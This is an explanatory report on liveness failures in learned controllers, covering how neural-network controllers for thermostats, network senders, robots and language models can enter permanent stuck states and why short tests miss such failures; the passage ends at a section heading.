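# Liveness failures in learned controllers: why a controller can work for a long time and then get stuck permanently

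## What is a liveness failure in a learned controller?

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that repeatedly observes a system and chooses the next action using a rule it learned in training. It has a liveness failure when it can reach a state after which the desired outcome never happens again. For example, a car might stop at a junction and never pull away, or a network sender might drop to its lowest rate and stay there. The program can keep observing and choosing actions after it gets stuck, and it may have worked well for a long time before that. The word "liveness" comes from the theory of computer programs. Most of the other terms come from control engineering and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error.

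### Controllers, policies and closed loops

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* opens with the example of a household thermostat set to 65°F when the air outside is at 50°F. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the controller compares the reading with the setting. It turns the furnace off when the room is slightly too warm, then on again when the house has lost enough heat to fall a little below the setting. A controller's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to its next action. The controller and the house form a closed loop because each one's output is the other's next input. A furnace that ran for ten minutes in every hour, whatever the temperature, would be an open loop.

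The state is everything that affects what happens next: the temperature of each room, the weather, whether the furnace is lit, and anything the controller holds in memory. The controller usually observes only part of the state. The textbook describes a house where new ovens were put against the wall behind the thermostat. When dinner is baking on a cold day, the ovens warm the thermostat, the furnace stays off, and the study gets very cold. The thermostat is following its rule correctly, but its reading no longer reflects the temperature in the rest of the house.

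A learned controller replaces the hand-written rule with a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, typically in a simulated house, and receives a number called the reward after each step. The reward might be minus the gap in degrees between the room temperature and the setting. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward. The simulation runs in episodes, each of which starts from some initial state and ends after a set number of steps, called the horizon. Imitation learning uses no reward and instead trains the network to reproduce the recorded actions of an expert, here perhaps an old thermostat. Both methods produce a function from observations to actions, and nobody has written down what that function does at temperatures that never came up in training.

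### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the correctness of a program into two types of property. A safety property requires that something will not happen, and a liveness property requires that something must happen. Lamport's example of liveness was that a program with correct input terminates. Robert Floyd had already shown how to prove termination for single-process programs, but few multiprocess programs were supposed to terminate, as Lamport later recalled, so the idea had to become more general. Controllers aren't meant to terminate either. A thermostat, for example, should keep bringing the room back to 65°F for as long as it runs.

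The exact definitions came later. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treated a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences, the acceptable ones. A property P is then:

- a safety property if every run that violates P has a step i such that no continuation of its first i states satisfies P;
- a liveness property if every finite run α has some continuation β such that α followed by β satisfies P.

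"The room never goes above 90°F" is a safety property. A reading of 95°F at 3:10 violates it, and no later reading can undo the violation. "The room eventually reaches 65°F" is a liveness property. A log of cold readings, however long, does not refute it, because the room might still warm up later. In Alpern and Schneider's phrase, "no partial execution is irremediable". *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) distinguishes the two by whether a finite part of a run can falsify the property: "always for safety, never for liveness".

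The useful liveness properties for controllers mostly require something to happen repeatedly. Alpern and Schneider list starvation freedom, which requires a process to make progress infinitely often, and guaranteed service, which requires that every request eventually gets an answer. The equivalent for a car is that whenever it stops, it later moves again. A car that moves again after ten thousand stops but never after the next one fails the requirement, because the requirement covers every stop.

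In the formal definition, the continuation β can be any sequence of states, including sequences that this house and thermostat could never produce. A finite run alone therefore cannot refute a liveness property, though it sometimes can when combined with knowledge of the program. Lamport (2025) notes in a footnote to *A Science of Concurrent Programs* that someone who knows which program produced a behavior can often tell that the good event will never come. Alpern and Schneider class freedom from deadlock (a standstill in which processes wait for one another) as a safety property, because a deadlock happens at an identifiable moment. Similarly, if a controller's hopeless states are known, "never enter one of these" is a safety property, and one log that shows the controller entering such a state is enough to refute it. With a neural network, however, nobody knows at the start which states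 are hopeless.

Engineers can avoid having to observe a controller forever by setting a deadline. A log of T steps is enough to refute the requirement "The room reaches 65°F within T steps." Henzinger (1992) observed in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that such a requirement has many characteristics of safety, although the same requirement without the time limit is classical liveness. But missing the deadline doesn't show that the controller is stuck. It may be slow and reach 65°F at step T + 1, and the log through step T would look the same.

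Liveness requires that something eventually happen, but sets no deadline. Lamport concedes that this makes it useless in theory, since a program that eventually terminates might take a billion years. He defends it as useful in practice because it is easier to prove that a program finishes than to prove that it finishes by a given time, and a program that never finishes will certainly not finish soon enough. This seems right for a controller that is meant to run for years. Another reason to separate whether a controller finishes from when it finishes is that a permanent failure prevents everything the controller would have done afterwards, whereas slowness only delays it.

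Safety requirements do not rule out liveness failures. Lamport notes that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. For example, a car that never starts moving will not run a red light. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a full specification generally needs both.

### What it means to be stuck

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, carry these definitions over to neural controllers. Time moves in steps. A function f gives the next state from the current state and the action, and the policy π gives the action from the state. Writing s for the current state and s' for the next one, the closed loop is

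s' = f(s, π(s)).

A violation of liveness is an infinite run of this loop in which no state is good.

Such a run settles into a region that it never leaves. A non-empty set of states B is absorbing if, for every s in B, the next state f(s, π(s)) is also in B. If the environment is partly random, every next state with nonzero probability must be in B. If B contains no good state, every state in B is a stuck state, because the loop can never leave B to reach a good one. Reinforcement learning texts also use "absorbing state" for the formal end of an episode, which is unrelated to getting stuck.

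This definition covers every liveness failure of the recurring kind in a loop without randomness. Suppose a run visits good states for a while, perhaps for a million steps, and then never again. The states it passes through after the last good one form a set that contains no good states. The successor of each state in the set is also in the set, so it is an absorbing set of the bad sort.

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, trained a network to dock one simulated spacecraft with another in two dimensions. The liveness requirement is that the moving craft eventually comes within half a metre of its target (for the proofs they used a slightly smaller square). The safety requirement is a speed limit of 0.2 metres per second plus a small allowance that grows with distance from the target. At one metre the limit is about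 0.202, so a craft moving at 0.3 metres per second there violates the safety requirement at that instant.

Suppose, for illustration, that the craft is at rest one metre behind its target on the same orbit, and that the network outputs zero thrust in that state. Every acceleration is then zero in the equations of motion that Mandal and colleagues use, so the next state equals the current one. The network receives the same input and gives the same output at every step, and B is a single point. The craft always obeys the speed limit but never docks.

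A stuck controller is easiest to notice when it stands still, but it can also cycle. For example, a delivery robot that cannot get through one doorway turns to another, finds that one blocked too, and turns back to the first, where its policy chooses the same action as before. Control engineers call such a repeating sequence a periodic orbit. A healthy thermostat also cycles all winter, so a cycle is a liveness failure only if it never passes through a good state. If the policy and environment are both deterministic, one exact repeat of the full state, with no good state in between, proves that the cycle will go on forever. A finite run can therefore settle a liveness question when enough is known about the system, and formal searches for violations make use of this.

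The last form is wandering without progress. For example, a vehicle can circle its goal at a constant distance, advancing at each step by an angle that is not a rational fraction of a full turn. It never returns to the same point and never gets closer to the goal. In a simulation, the vehicle would eventually repeat a state, because numbers in a computer have finite precision and a deterministic loop with finitely many states must repeat one. But the cycle is so long that no state repeats within any reasonable time. The actions look varied and purposeful, so someone watching the log could detect the failure only by measuring the distance to the goal.

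### Traps made by the world and traps made by the policy

Some absorbing sets trap the system under any policy. A robot with a flat battery cannot move, and a robot that has fallen over cannot get up if none of its limbs is strong enough to right it. These are world-made traps, meaning that no sequence of actions leads from the state s to a good state. A trap is policy-made if such a sequence exists but the policy never selects it.

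A trap is policy-made if a different controller, given the same machine in the same state, could recover, and world-made if no controller could. The thermostat can fail either way. According to Pearson's textbook, a furnace must produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day. If it can't, the room stays cold whatever the controller does, and the trap is world-made for as long as the cold weather lasts. Now suppose the furnace is powerful enough, but the controller is a network whose training never included a room below 45°F. During a power cut the room falls to 38°F. When the power returns, the network's output at 38°F happens to be "off". The room stays cold, so the network keeps receiving similar readings and keeps the furnace off. This trap is policy-made, because a ten-dollar mechanical thermostat would turn the furnace on and warm the house. The hovering spacecraft is also in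 a policy-made trap, since a brief push towards the target would free it, and so is a robotaxi that sits in traffic with a working motor and a clear lane ahead.

It is not always clear whether the world or the controller made the trap. A fallen robot's trap is world-made if its arms can't push it back up. A controller that can escape a trap may also need something the original lacked, such as a memory of what it has already tried or a second thermometer in the study. It still counts as a different controller as long as the machine's means of acting are the same. Whether a system is stuck forever also depends on what f includes. The cold house is stuck forever if the model of the environment assumes permanent winter, but a warm spring might raise the reading back into the range where the network behaves sensibly.

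A policy can also steer into a world-made trap, as when a robot travels too far from its charger to get back. No controller can recover from that, but a better one would have turned back earlier. Designers know in advance that a flat battery is bad, so they can forbid it with an ordinary safety requirement. Policy-made traps, the main subject of this report, are harder to forbid because their location depends on the details of the trained network. Retraining on the same data may move them, remove them or create new ones, and an engineer who studied only the machine and its surroundings would not find them.

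Machine learning researchers also commonly call a training run "stuck" when the reward per episode stops rising and further training does not improve the network. In that case, the process that changes π has stalled. In a liveness failure, π is fixed and the state of the closed loop has stalled, typically long after training ended. Either problem can occur without the other. Training can level off at a mediocre reward and still produce a thermostat that heats the house every day for years, though clumsily. If the reward instead climbs steadily to an excellent level, the thermostat may work perfectly until the first time the room drops to 38°F, then get stuck permanently.

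## How does a working controller come to have a state it cannot leave?

The network that left the furnace off at 38°F did not break during the power cut. A fixed deterministic rule gives the same action every time it receives the same input. Usually this does no harm, because the action changes the system and the next input is different. But if an action leads straight back to the input that produced it, the controller repeats that action forever. Such an input can exist from the day training ends and have no effect until some event brings the system to it.

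In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) describe such a state precisely for congestion control, the task of deciding how fast a computer should send data over a shared link. The controller they examined, Custard, receives a short history of its own sending rates and the link's responses. They asked whether any history x with a constant rate, no loss and a constant delay makes the controller leave its rate unchanged. If such a history exists and the sender is alone on a link with spare capacity, the next history is x again, and the spare capacity could go unused forever.

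Many controllers take a window of recent history as input. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) describes how this window shifts by one place and gains one new entry at each step. Two successive windows can therefore be identical only if all their entries are the same, since the first entry must equal the second, the second must equal the third, and so on. This means the controller can freeze on a single input only after the system has looked perfectly steady for the whole length of the window. That is awkward because a steady system is often healthy, and changing nothing is often the right response to it.

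The controller takes the same action whenever it receives the same input, but the next input may differ if something outside the window has changed, such as another sender leaving the link. A repeated window is therefore weaker evidence of a permanent loop than a repeat of the full state. It is enough to prove the loop permanent only if nothing the environment can do would change the controller's behavior.

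### A sender that gets stuck at its lowest rate

The sender in this example is invented, with a rule simple enough to check by hand. It uses a link with a capacity of 100 units per step and loses data whenever it sends faster than that. It changes its rate in steps of 10 and never goes below 10. Its input is its last three rates, each with a note of whether data went missing. The rule has three parts:

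- if any of the three entries shows loss, lower the rate by 10 (or stay at 10 if it is already there);
- if there is no loss and the rates differ, raise the rate by 10;
- if there is no loss and the rates are equal, hold the rate.

Normally, the sender climbs to 110 and loses data. That loss stays in the window for three decisions, so the rate falls to 100, then 90, then 80. The window then covers only those three rates, at which no data was lost, so the sender climbs again. The rate cycles through 110, 100, 90, 80, 90 and 100, averaging 95.

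Now suppose the link has an outage, during which every step shows loss whatever the rate. The table shows two outages. One lasts six steps and begins when the rate is 80, the lowest point of the normal cycle. The other lasts ten steps and begins when the rate is 110, the highest point.

| Step | Six-step outage: rate | Loss | Ten-step outage: rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | yes | 110 | yes |
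| 2 | 70 | yes | 100 | yes |
| 3 | 60 | yes | 90 | yes |
| 4 | 50 | yes | 80 | yes |
| 5 | 40 | yes | 70 | yes |
| 6 | 30 | yes | 60 | yes |
| 7 | 20 | no | 50 | yes |
| 8 | 10 | no | 40 | yes |
| 9 | 10 | no | 30 | yes |
| 10 | 20 | no | 20 | yes |
| 11 | 30 | no | 10 | no |
| 12 | 40 | no | 10 | no |
| 13 | 50 | no | 10 | no |
| 14 | 60 | no | 10 | no |

After the six-step outage, the loss from step 6 stays in the window until the sender has chosen its rate for step 9. By then the rate is at the floor. At step 10 the window holds 20, 10 and 10 with no loss. The rates differ, so the sender raises its rate, and by step 19 it is back at 110 and in its normal cycle.

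The rate is already at 10 in the first loss-free step after the ten-step outage. It stays there for two more steps, while the last loss leaves the window. At step 14 the window contains 10, 10 and 10 with no loss, so the sender keeps its rate. The next window is identical, so the sender stays at 10 forever, even though the link could carry ten times as much.

Which of these happens depends on the rate in the last step of the outage. If it is 30 or more, the next three rates include one above 10, and the sender recovers. If it is 20 or less, the next three rates are all 10. An outage of n steps that begins at rate r ends at r − 10(n − 1), so it traps the sender if n is at least r/10 − 1, which is seven steps from 80 and ten steps from 110. Outages of six steps or fewer never trap the sender, and outages of ten or more always do. For lengths in between, the result depends on where in the cycle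 the outage begins. A seven-step outage traps the sender from one of the six points in the cycle, an eight-step outage from three, and a nine-step outage from five.

After that, no change on the link can get the sender out of this state. Another outage puts loss in the window, which triggers a rate cut, but the rate is already at the floor. Doubling the capacity produces no loss, so the rule keeps the rate where it is. The policy causes the trap, since a single unprompted rise to 20 would end it.

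Each part of the rule looks sensible alone. Three equal rates without loss suggest a settled link, and a floor keeps the connection alive. A window of 50, 50 and 50 would also lead the rule to choose 50 again, but that window never occurs in normal operation because the rule changes the rate at every step except at the floor, where "lower" leaves it unchanged. If long outages come once a year, the sender may average 95 for a year, and its log will show no decline before the failure because its last normal cycle is identical to its first.

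### Cycles through several states

The trap can also be a loop of several steps, called a periodic orbit, like the delivery robot's route between two blocked doorways. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that such an orbit exists.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar failure in robot arms trained to imitate recorded demonstrations. The controllers received only the two most recent camera frames. In a task that involved screwing a leg into a table top, the simulated arm often hovered over the leg, repeating approach movements that looked correct but never closing its gripper. Zeng and colleagues explain that this can happen even if no demonstration contains a loop. If one demonstration passes from position A to position B and another passes from B to A, each on its way to somewhere else, a controller that observes only the current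 position learns both moves and can alternate between them. They also point out that an arm that carries out several planned actions before looking again cannot get caught in a cycle shorter than that plan, because it makes no new decision at the point where the loop would close.

These runs had a time limit about 1.2 times as long as the longest demonstration, so they don't show that the arms would have circled forever. The controllers drew their actions partly at random, which should make many repetitions of a cycle very unlikely. But Zeng and colleagues found that an arm that repeated a cycle once was likely to repeat it many times. They attribute this to the network overfitting instead of learning the true mixture of the expert's actions.

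A learned rule can also favor a cycle because going round is easier to learn than making progress. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines language models that write long chains of reasoning and sometimes keep repeating the same passage. Suppose the training examples make progress with probability 1 − p and return to an earlier point with probability p. The right way to make progress depends on the situation, and the model cannot tell n possible situations apart. Pipis and colleagues prove that the best such a model can do is give each of the n progress moves a probability of (1 − p)/n, while the backward move keeps probability p. They trained small networks on a path-finding puzzle with p = 0.3 and five branches, so each branch should get 0.14, less than the 0.3 for going back. A model that always picks its most probable move would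 therefore go back every time, although 70% of its training examples went forward. The trained networks did loop heavily when they picked moves this way.

Pipis and colleagues found the same tendency in published models answering competition mathematics problems. They counted an answer as looping if some run of 30 tokens (words or parts of words) appeared at least 20 times. When the models always chose the most probable next token, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger model whose answers it had learned from looped in 4%.

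A language model's input is all the text so far, which grows with every word, so the same input never recurs. Its loops therefore need a different explanation from the sender's. Pipis and colleagues report that the more often the text has repeated a passage, the more likely the model is to repeat it again. Eliyahu and colleagues describe a related difficulty in searching for exact repeats. If the state includes a running counter, no state ever recurs, even when the rest of the state repeats.

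### Memory that drifts outside its training range

Some controllers carry an internal memory instead of a fixed history window. In a recurrent network, this memory is a list of numbers that the network updates at each step from the old numbers and the latest observation, then uses to choose its action. The state of the closed loop includes this memory, so the same observation can lead to different actions at different times, which can be useful. In *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026), a recurrent controller for a walking robot kept up a steady rhythm of 5.3 cycles per second even when its joint readings arrived 320 milliseconds later than usual, while a controller without memory became erratic.

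But memory adds another way to fail, because it can drift out of its normal range simply as time passes, whereas the sender needed an outage. Training usually starts each episode with a blank memory and stops at the horizon. If the horizon is 500 steps, the network has never had to act on the memory it will hold at step 3,000. That memory may contain numbers unlike any that arose in training, even if the outside world looks entirely familiar.

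The most detailed evidence comes from recurrent language models. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) examined Mamba-2 models trained on passages of 2,048 tokens. The models' predictions often got much worse beyond that length. In one model, the spread of the numbers in memory was almost twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's "unexplored states hypothesis" is that the models fail on long texts because their memory enters states that never arose in training.

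They tested this by briefly training the models from various starting memories. Pure random noise did little. Noise with the same mean and variance as real memories helped the two smaller models but not the largest. Memories that the model had reached at the end of other texts fixed all three after 100 training steps, or about 0.02% of the original training. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, because the repair worked best when the starting memories were most realistic. The results also show that large values in memory are not harmful in themselves, because the repaired models had larger values than the originals at almost every position. Those values no longer changed much with time.

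Memory can also fade. *LongMamba* (2025) attributes failures on long texts to stored information decaying exponentially towards zero when the text is much longer than the training texts. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) found that a model learns to discard old information only if its training texts exceed a certain length, which grows in proportion to the size of the memory.

Those experiments measured how well a model predicts text, which does not involve controlling a robot or a link. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested controllers in a closed loop in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*. They used reinforcement learning to train networks to reach three goals in a maze with hidden walls, in attempts of at most 500 steps. Then they froze the networks and ran them for 4,000 steps on repeated attempts at one maze, without clearing the memory between attempts. For comparison, they repeated the runs but cleared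 the memory before every attempt. The table gives the average number of goals reached in the first and last 500 steps.

| Type of memory | Memory kept: first, last | Memory wiped: first, last |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size summary, overwritten at each update | 25.0, 26.6 | 21.4, 22.2 |
| The same summary, with each update added to the old one | 20.8, 5.0 | 20.4, 21.2 |
| Standard recurrent network (GRU) | 17.6, 19.1 | 14.9, 15.7 |
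| Growing list of summaries | 19.5, 1.8 | 21.1, 22.2 |
| Full record of every step | 8.4, 0.8 | 3.6, 0.7 |

The controllers in the first two rows both update their summary every 32 steps, but one overwrites the old summary and the other adds to it. If no single update can exceed a size ν, the overwritten summary never exceeds ν, while the accumulated summary can reach its starting size plus bν after b updates. Training involved about 15 updates and the long run about 125. Wang and colleagues found that the accumulated summary drifted steadily in one direction until it was tens of times larger than the overwritten one. The controller's performance collapsed as the summary grew, and wiping the memory prevented the collapse.

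So the cause lies in what the second controller carries from one attempt to the next, but Wang and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the growth itself causes the damage. In another task, finding a key and a door in a dark room, the same controller performed well for all 4,000 steps. Training for that task had included repeated attempts in the same room, whereas each training run in the maze had been a single attempt. That difference might explain the result, though nobody has tested it. Drift also does not fully explain the decline of the controller with a full record, which occurred even when its memory was wiped.

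These controllers still reached five goals in 500 steps, so they were not stuck in the strict sense, and 4,000 steps cannot show what happens later. The experiment does show that a controller can work throughout its training length and then lose most of its ability while the maze stays the same. Recurrent memory alone doesn't explain the decline, since the standard recurrent network in the third row held steady.

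### Inputs that hide the difference between waiting and being stuck

A controller can respond to a difference between two situations only if that difference appears in its input. *UniMem* (2026) uses the term "perceptual aliasing" for two moments that produce nearly identical observations but require different actions. The stuck sender is an example. Its window contains three rates of 10 without loss whether the link's capacity is 10, or the capacity is 100 and the sender is not testing higher rates. Holding the rate at 10 is right in the first case and disastrous in the second.

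This problem occurs in ordinary robot tasks. *Remember What Changes the Odds* (2026) describes a robot at rest beside a button. The camera may show the same scene before a press, after a failed press and after a successful one, but the robot should press in the first case, try again in the second and move on in the third. In *AGM* (2026), a robot had to pick up and place a cube five times and then press a button. The scene looked the same at the start of every repetition, and a controller that relied on the current image never completed the task. In *ActiveArena* (2026), a robot without memory had to arrange blocks of different sizes. It placed the medium block correctly, then went back and handled it repeatedly instead of looking for the small one.

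Waiting is especially risky because the scene looks the same throughout the wait. Suppose an expert pauses for nine steps before a delicate movement and starts it on the tenth. A controller that observes only the current scene has nine examples of "wait" and one of "go" for the same input. If it always picks the most common action, it waits forever. If it chose "go" at random one time in ten, it would take ten steps on average to start, and would still be waiting after 50 steps in only about 0.5% of cases. Zeng and colleagues give a similar example and warn that a controller that predicts waiting too often "may idle forever". Adding a second camera frame from a tenth of a second earlier would show that the arm is still, but not how long it has been still.

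A longer history can supply the missing information. Zeng and colleagues gave their controllers up to 20 frames and trained them on 1,000 demonstrations in which a scripted expert deliberately paused and repeated movements. The best of these controllers succeeded in 93.2% of runs while taking fewer than four actions between observations. The best two-frame controller reached 90.6%, but only by taking six actions between observations.

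More history helps only if the rule uses it. If the invented sender applied the same rule to its last five rates instead of three, its normal cycle would dip to 60, because each loss would stay in the window longer. A five-step outage would then be enough to trap it, whereas trapping the three-entry version took an outage of at least seven steps. The longer window would eventually fill with five equal rates, and the rule would hold the rate there as before.

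Training can also produce a controller that fails to distinguish two histories, even though its memory has room for the difference. In *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (2019), recurrent networks learned a small task by trial and error. Without added measures to encourage exploration or stabilize learning, two common types of network failed in 28% and 20% of training runs. In the failed runs, two different histories left almost identical memories, so the network could no longer choose different actions for them. Other training methods made these failures much rarer.

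A network may even store the wrong thing. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, Zhang and An (2026) tested a published robot controller that has memory. The instruction was to place a cube on a target three times and then press a button. They inserted two five-second pauses with no change in the scene. The robot pressed the button after only two placements, at almost the same moment as in a run without pauses. Its memory appeared to track elapsed time instead of completed placements. When Zhang and An kept the pause frames out of the memory, the robot completed all three placements.

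## Why do ordinary tests miss the failure?

A test reveals a liveness failure only if the controller gets stuck during the test. The simulation must be able to produce the event that triggers the failure, and the test must run long enough for that event to happen. The invented sender from the previous section shows how much testing this can take, because its chance of getting stuck is easy to calculate.

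### How long the sender takes to get stuck

Suppose an outage has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting at each step, and 1 outage in 100 traps the sender at its lowest rate. After any other outage, the sender returns to its normal cycle. If each outage counts as one step, the sender is always in one of three states: normal, outage or stuck. This model is an absorbing Markov chain, a system that moves between states at random, with chances that depend only on its current state, until it enters a state it never leaves.

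The chances of moving among the states that are not absorbing form a matrix called Q:

| From | To normal | To outage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| Outage | 0.99 | 0 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.99 because the remaining 0.01 is the chance of getting stuck. Let t be the list of expected waiting times until the sender gets stuck, one for each starting state. Any wait consists of one step plus the expected wait from wherever that step leads, so t = 1 + Qt, where 1 stands for a column of ones. Solving for t gives

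t = (I − Q)⁻¹ · 1,

where I is the identity matrix. For this Q, the top row of the inverse is 1,000,000 and 100. These are the average numbers of steps that a sender starting in its normal cycle spends in normal running and in outages before it gets stuck. Together they come to 1,000,100 steps, or about 28 hours at ten steps a second. Counting each outage as one step makes little difference. If an outage and the recovery from it took 20 steps on average, the total would be 1,002,000.

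The hazard rate is the chance per step of getting stuck, given that it has not happened yet. Here it is constant at about one in a million, so a sender that has worked for a week is as likely to get stuck in the next hour as a new one. Among many such senders, half would be stuck after about 19 hours and 97% after 100 hours.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose an engineer tests the sender in 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. The chance that it gets stuck in at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5%, so about 90% of such tests would miss the failure.

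The mean score gives almost no warning either. Each episode has a 0.1% chance of trapping the sender, on average about halfway through. The rate then falls from an average of 95 to 10, a loss of 89%, so the expected score falls by 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.89, or about 0.045%. Most tests show no fall at all, and one that includes the failure shows a fall of roughly half a percent. But in a single 100-hour run, the expected average rate is only about 33, because the sender spends most of that time stuck.

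A clean test only puts an upper bound on the hazard rate. If the hazard rate is h, the chance of n steps without a failure is (1 − h)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives h ≈ 3/n, so after n clean steps, one can say with 95% confidence that the hazard rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The engineer's 100,000 clean steps therefore show only that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000, and a controller at that limit would get stuck after 56 minutes on average. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean steps, or 83 hours at the sender's normal speed.

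Stricter requirements need much longer tests. If an operator wants 95% confidence that a sender has less than a 1% chance of getting stuck within a year, the test must cover about 300 years of running without getting stuck. In simulation, a thousand copies, each running a hundred times faster than real time, would finish in a little over a day. Testing physical robots for a total of 300 years would take a very large fleet or a very long time.

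### When many short runs can replace one long run

Because the sender's hazard rate is constant, it makes almost no difference whether an engineer runs three million steps continuously or in 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. Short episodes are also easier to run in parallel. They can replace a long run if the hazard rate doesn't change with time and the episodes start from the conditions the controller would meet in long use. These requirements are related because a system that takes a long time to get stuck usually settles into a steady mix of states first, and the hazard rate is constant if the episodes start from that mix.

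An episode must also be long enough to contain the whole failure. Only an outage of at least seven steps can trap a sender that was in its normal cycle, so six-step episodes can never show the problem, however many are run. The table compares several tests of the sender.

| Test | Total steps | Chance that the sender gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| 100 episodes of 1,000 steps | 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps | 3 million | about 95% |
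| One run of 3 million steps | 3 million | about 95% |
| 1 million episodes of six steps, each starting in the normal cycle | 6 million | 0 |
| One run in which outages last at most six steps and are at least 20 steps apart | 1 billion | 0 |

Short tests can't replace a long run when something changes slowly during the run and every reset restores it. One example is the Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot that Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained without resets in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*. The network's inputs included the angle of the robot's front tip, which has no upper or lower limit. In one run, this angle drifted from 0 to −50 radians, about eight full turns, over the first million steps. That averages about three degrees per 1,000 steps, so a test that reset the robot every 1,000 steps would hardly ever include an angle far from the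 start. A full turn leaves the robot in the same physical position, but gives the network an input it has not received before. When Wan and colleagues kept the angle within one turn, three of the four learning algorithms they tried did far better. These networks were still learning as they ran, but a drifting input could cause the same trouble for a controller that has finished training.

Queues can drift in the same way. In *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2024) trained networks to choose which of several queues to serve, in a single run with no resets. PPO, a standard algorithm, kept choosing empty queues while jobs piled up elsewhere. Pavse and colleagues plotted the cost against time, so a curve that kept rising showed that the system was moving further from its target. Short episodes that start with empty queues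 would make the growth much harder to notice. A queue that grows by one job every 100 steps on average holds only ten jobs at the end of a 1,000-step episode, but 10,000 after a million steps.

Counters cause a more abrupt version of the same problem. Researchers test reinforcement learning on Atari games run in an emulator, a program that imitates the original console. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found that when the score in the game Asterix reached one million, the emulator sent a reward of minus one million and the count restarted from zero. Their program was playing almost perfectly, but its recorded scores looked random. Repeating episodes that end before the score reaches one million cannot reveal this, because the hazard rate is zero until the counter reaches its limit, at which point the reset is certain.

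Internal memory causes trouble for the same reason. A test that wiped the memory before every attempt would have missed the decline of the previous section's maze controller, whose summary kept growing. One remedy is to save the full state of the closed loop, including the controller's memory, at late points in a few long runs and start the short episodes from those states.

### Telling whether the hazard rate is constant

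When failure times from many runs are pooled, a constant hazard rate can look like a falling one. Imagine 100 senders on bad lines, each with a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000 per step, and 100 on good lines, each with a rate of one in a million. About 63 of the senders on bad lines get stuck in the first 1,000 steps. After 10,000 steps almost all of them are stuck, and further failures are very rare. Senders seem to become more reliable with age because those on bad lines fail first, although no sender's hazard rate has changed.

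This problem has affected research on AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) measured a task's length by the time a human would need for it, and proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that time, called a constant hazard rate. The agent's half-life is then the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. Later analyses fitted curves that suggested a falling hazard rate, and in 2026 Ord concluded that the rate probably declines as a task goes on. But Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proved that the usual curve of success against task length cannot establish this, because the same curve can come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, or from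 tasks on which the rate rises.

Repeating the same task helps separate these explanations. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all tasks of a certain length. If each task is a coin flip, two independent runs both succeed on 25% of them. If the agent always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, both runs succeed on 50%. Zhao shows how to use this agreement between runs to estimate changes in the hazard rate over time, under certain assumptions about how difficulty varies. The equivalent test for a controller is to run it several times on the same link or in the same building before combining results across links or buildings.

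Zhao assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two language models by checking each step of the answer. The models were less accurate on the shared steps when the task asked for twice as many steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of data in the prompt. So a short task may not be a fair sample of the beginning of a long one, at least if the agent can tell from its input how long the task is. That condition holds for a robot that receives a longer instruction for a longer job, but not for a thermostat.

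These experiments concern task failure in general, including mistakes an agent might later have corrected. But the same reasoning applies to any attempt to predict long runs from short ones.

### When the simulator leaves out the cause

The rule of three limits the hazard rate in the simulator, but that limit applies to the real world only if the simulator produces the dangerous events as often as the real world does. If a simulator never produces an outage of more than six steps and always leaves the sender time to recover, the sender's hazard rate there is zero. Even a billion simulated steps without a failure would then not limit the hazard rate on a real link that has longer outages or leaves less time to recover.

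A simulator can match the average loss rate of a real link and still miss the failure. Suppose real outages last five steps on average, so that they affect about 1 step in 2,000. An engineer who measures this might build a simulator that drops data in 1 step out of 2,000, independently at each step. The losses now come singly instead of in long runs. The sender would most likely get stuck in this simulator after three losses exactly three steps apart, beginning when its rate is 80. The sender is at 80 for one step in six, so the chance per step is about (1/6) × (1/2,000)³, or one in 48 billion. It would run for around 150 years before getting stuck, compared with 28 hours on the real link.

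More testing in that simulator would make the engineer more confident in a false conclusion. To find the mistake, the engineer would have to compare how long losses last in the simulator and on the real link, because the average loss is the same in both.

### Time limits, resets and random actions

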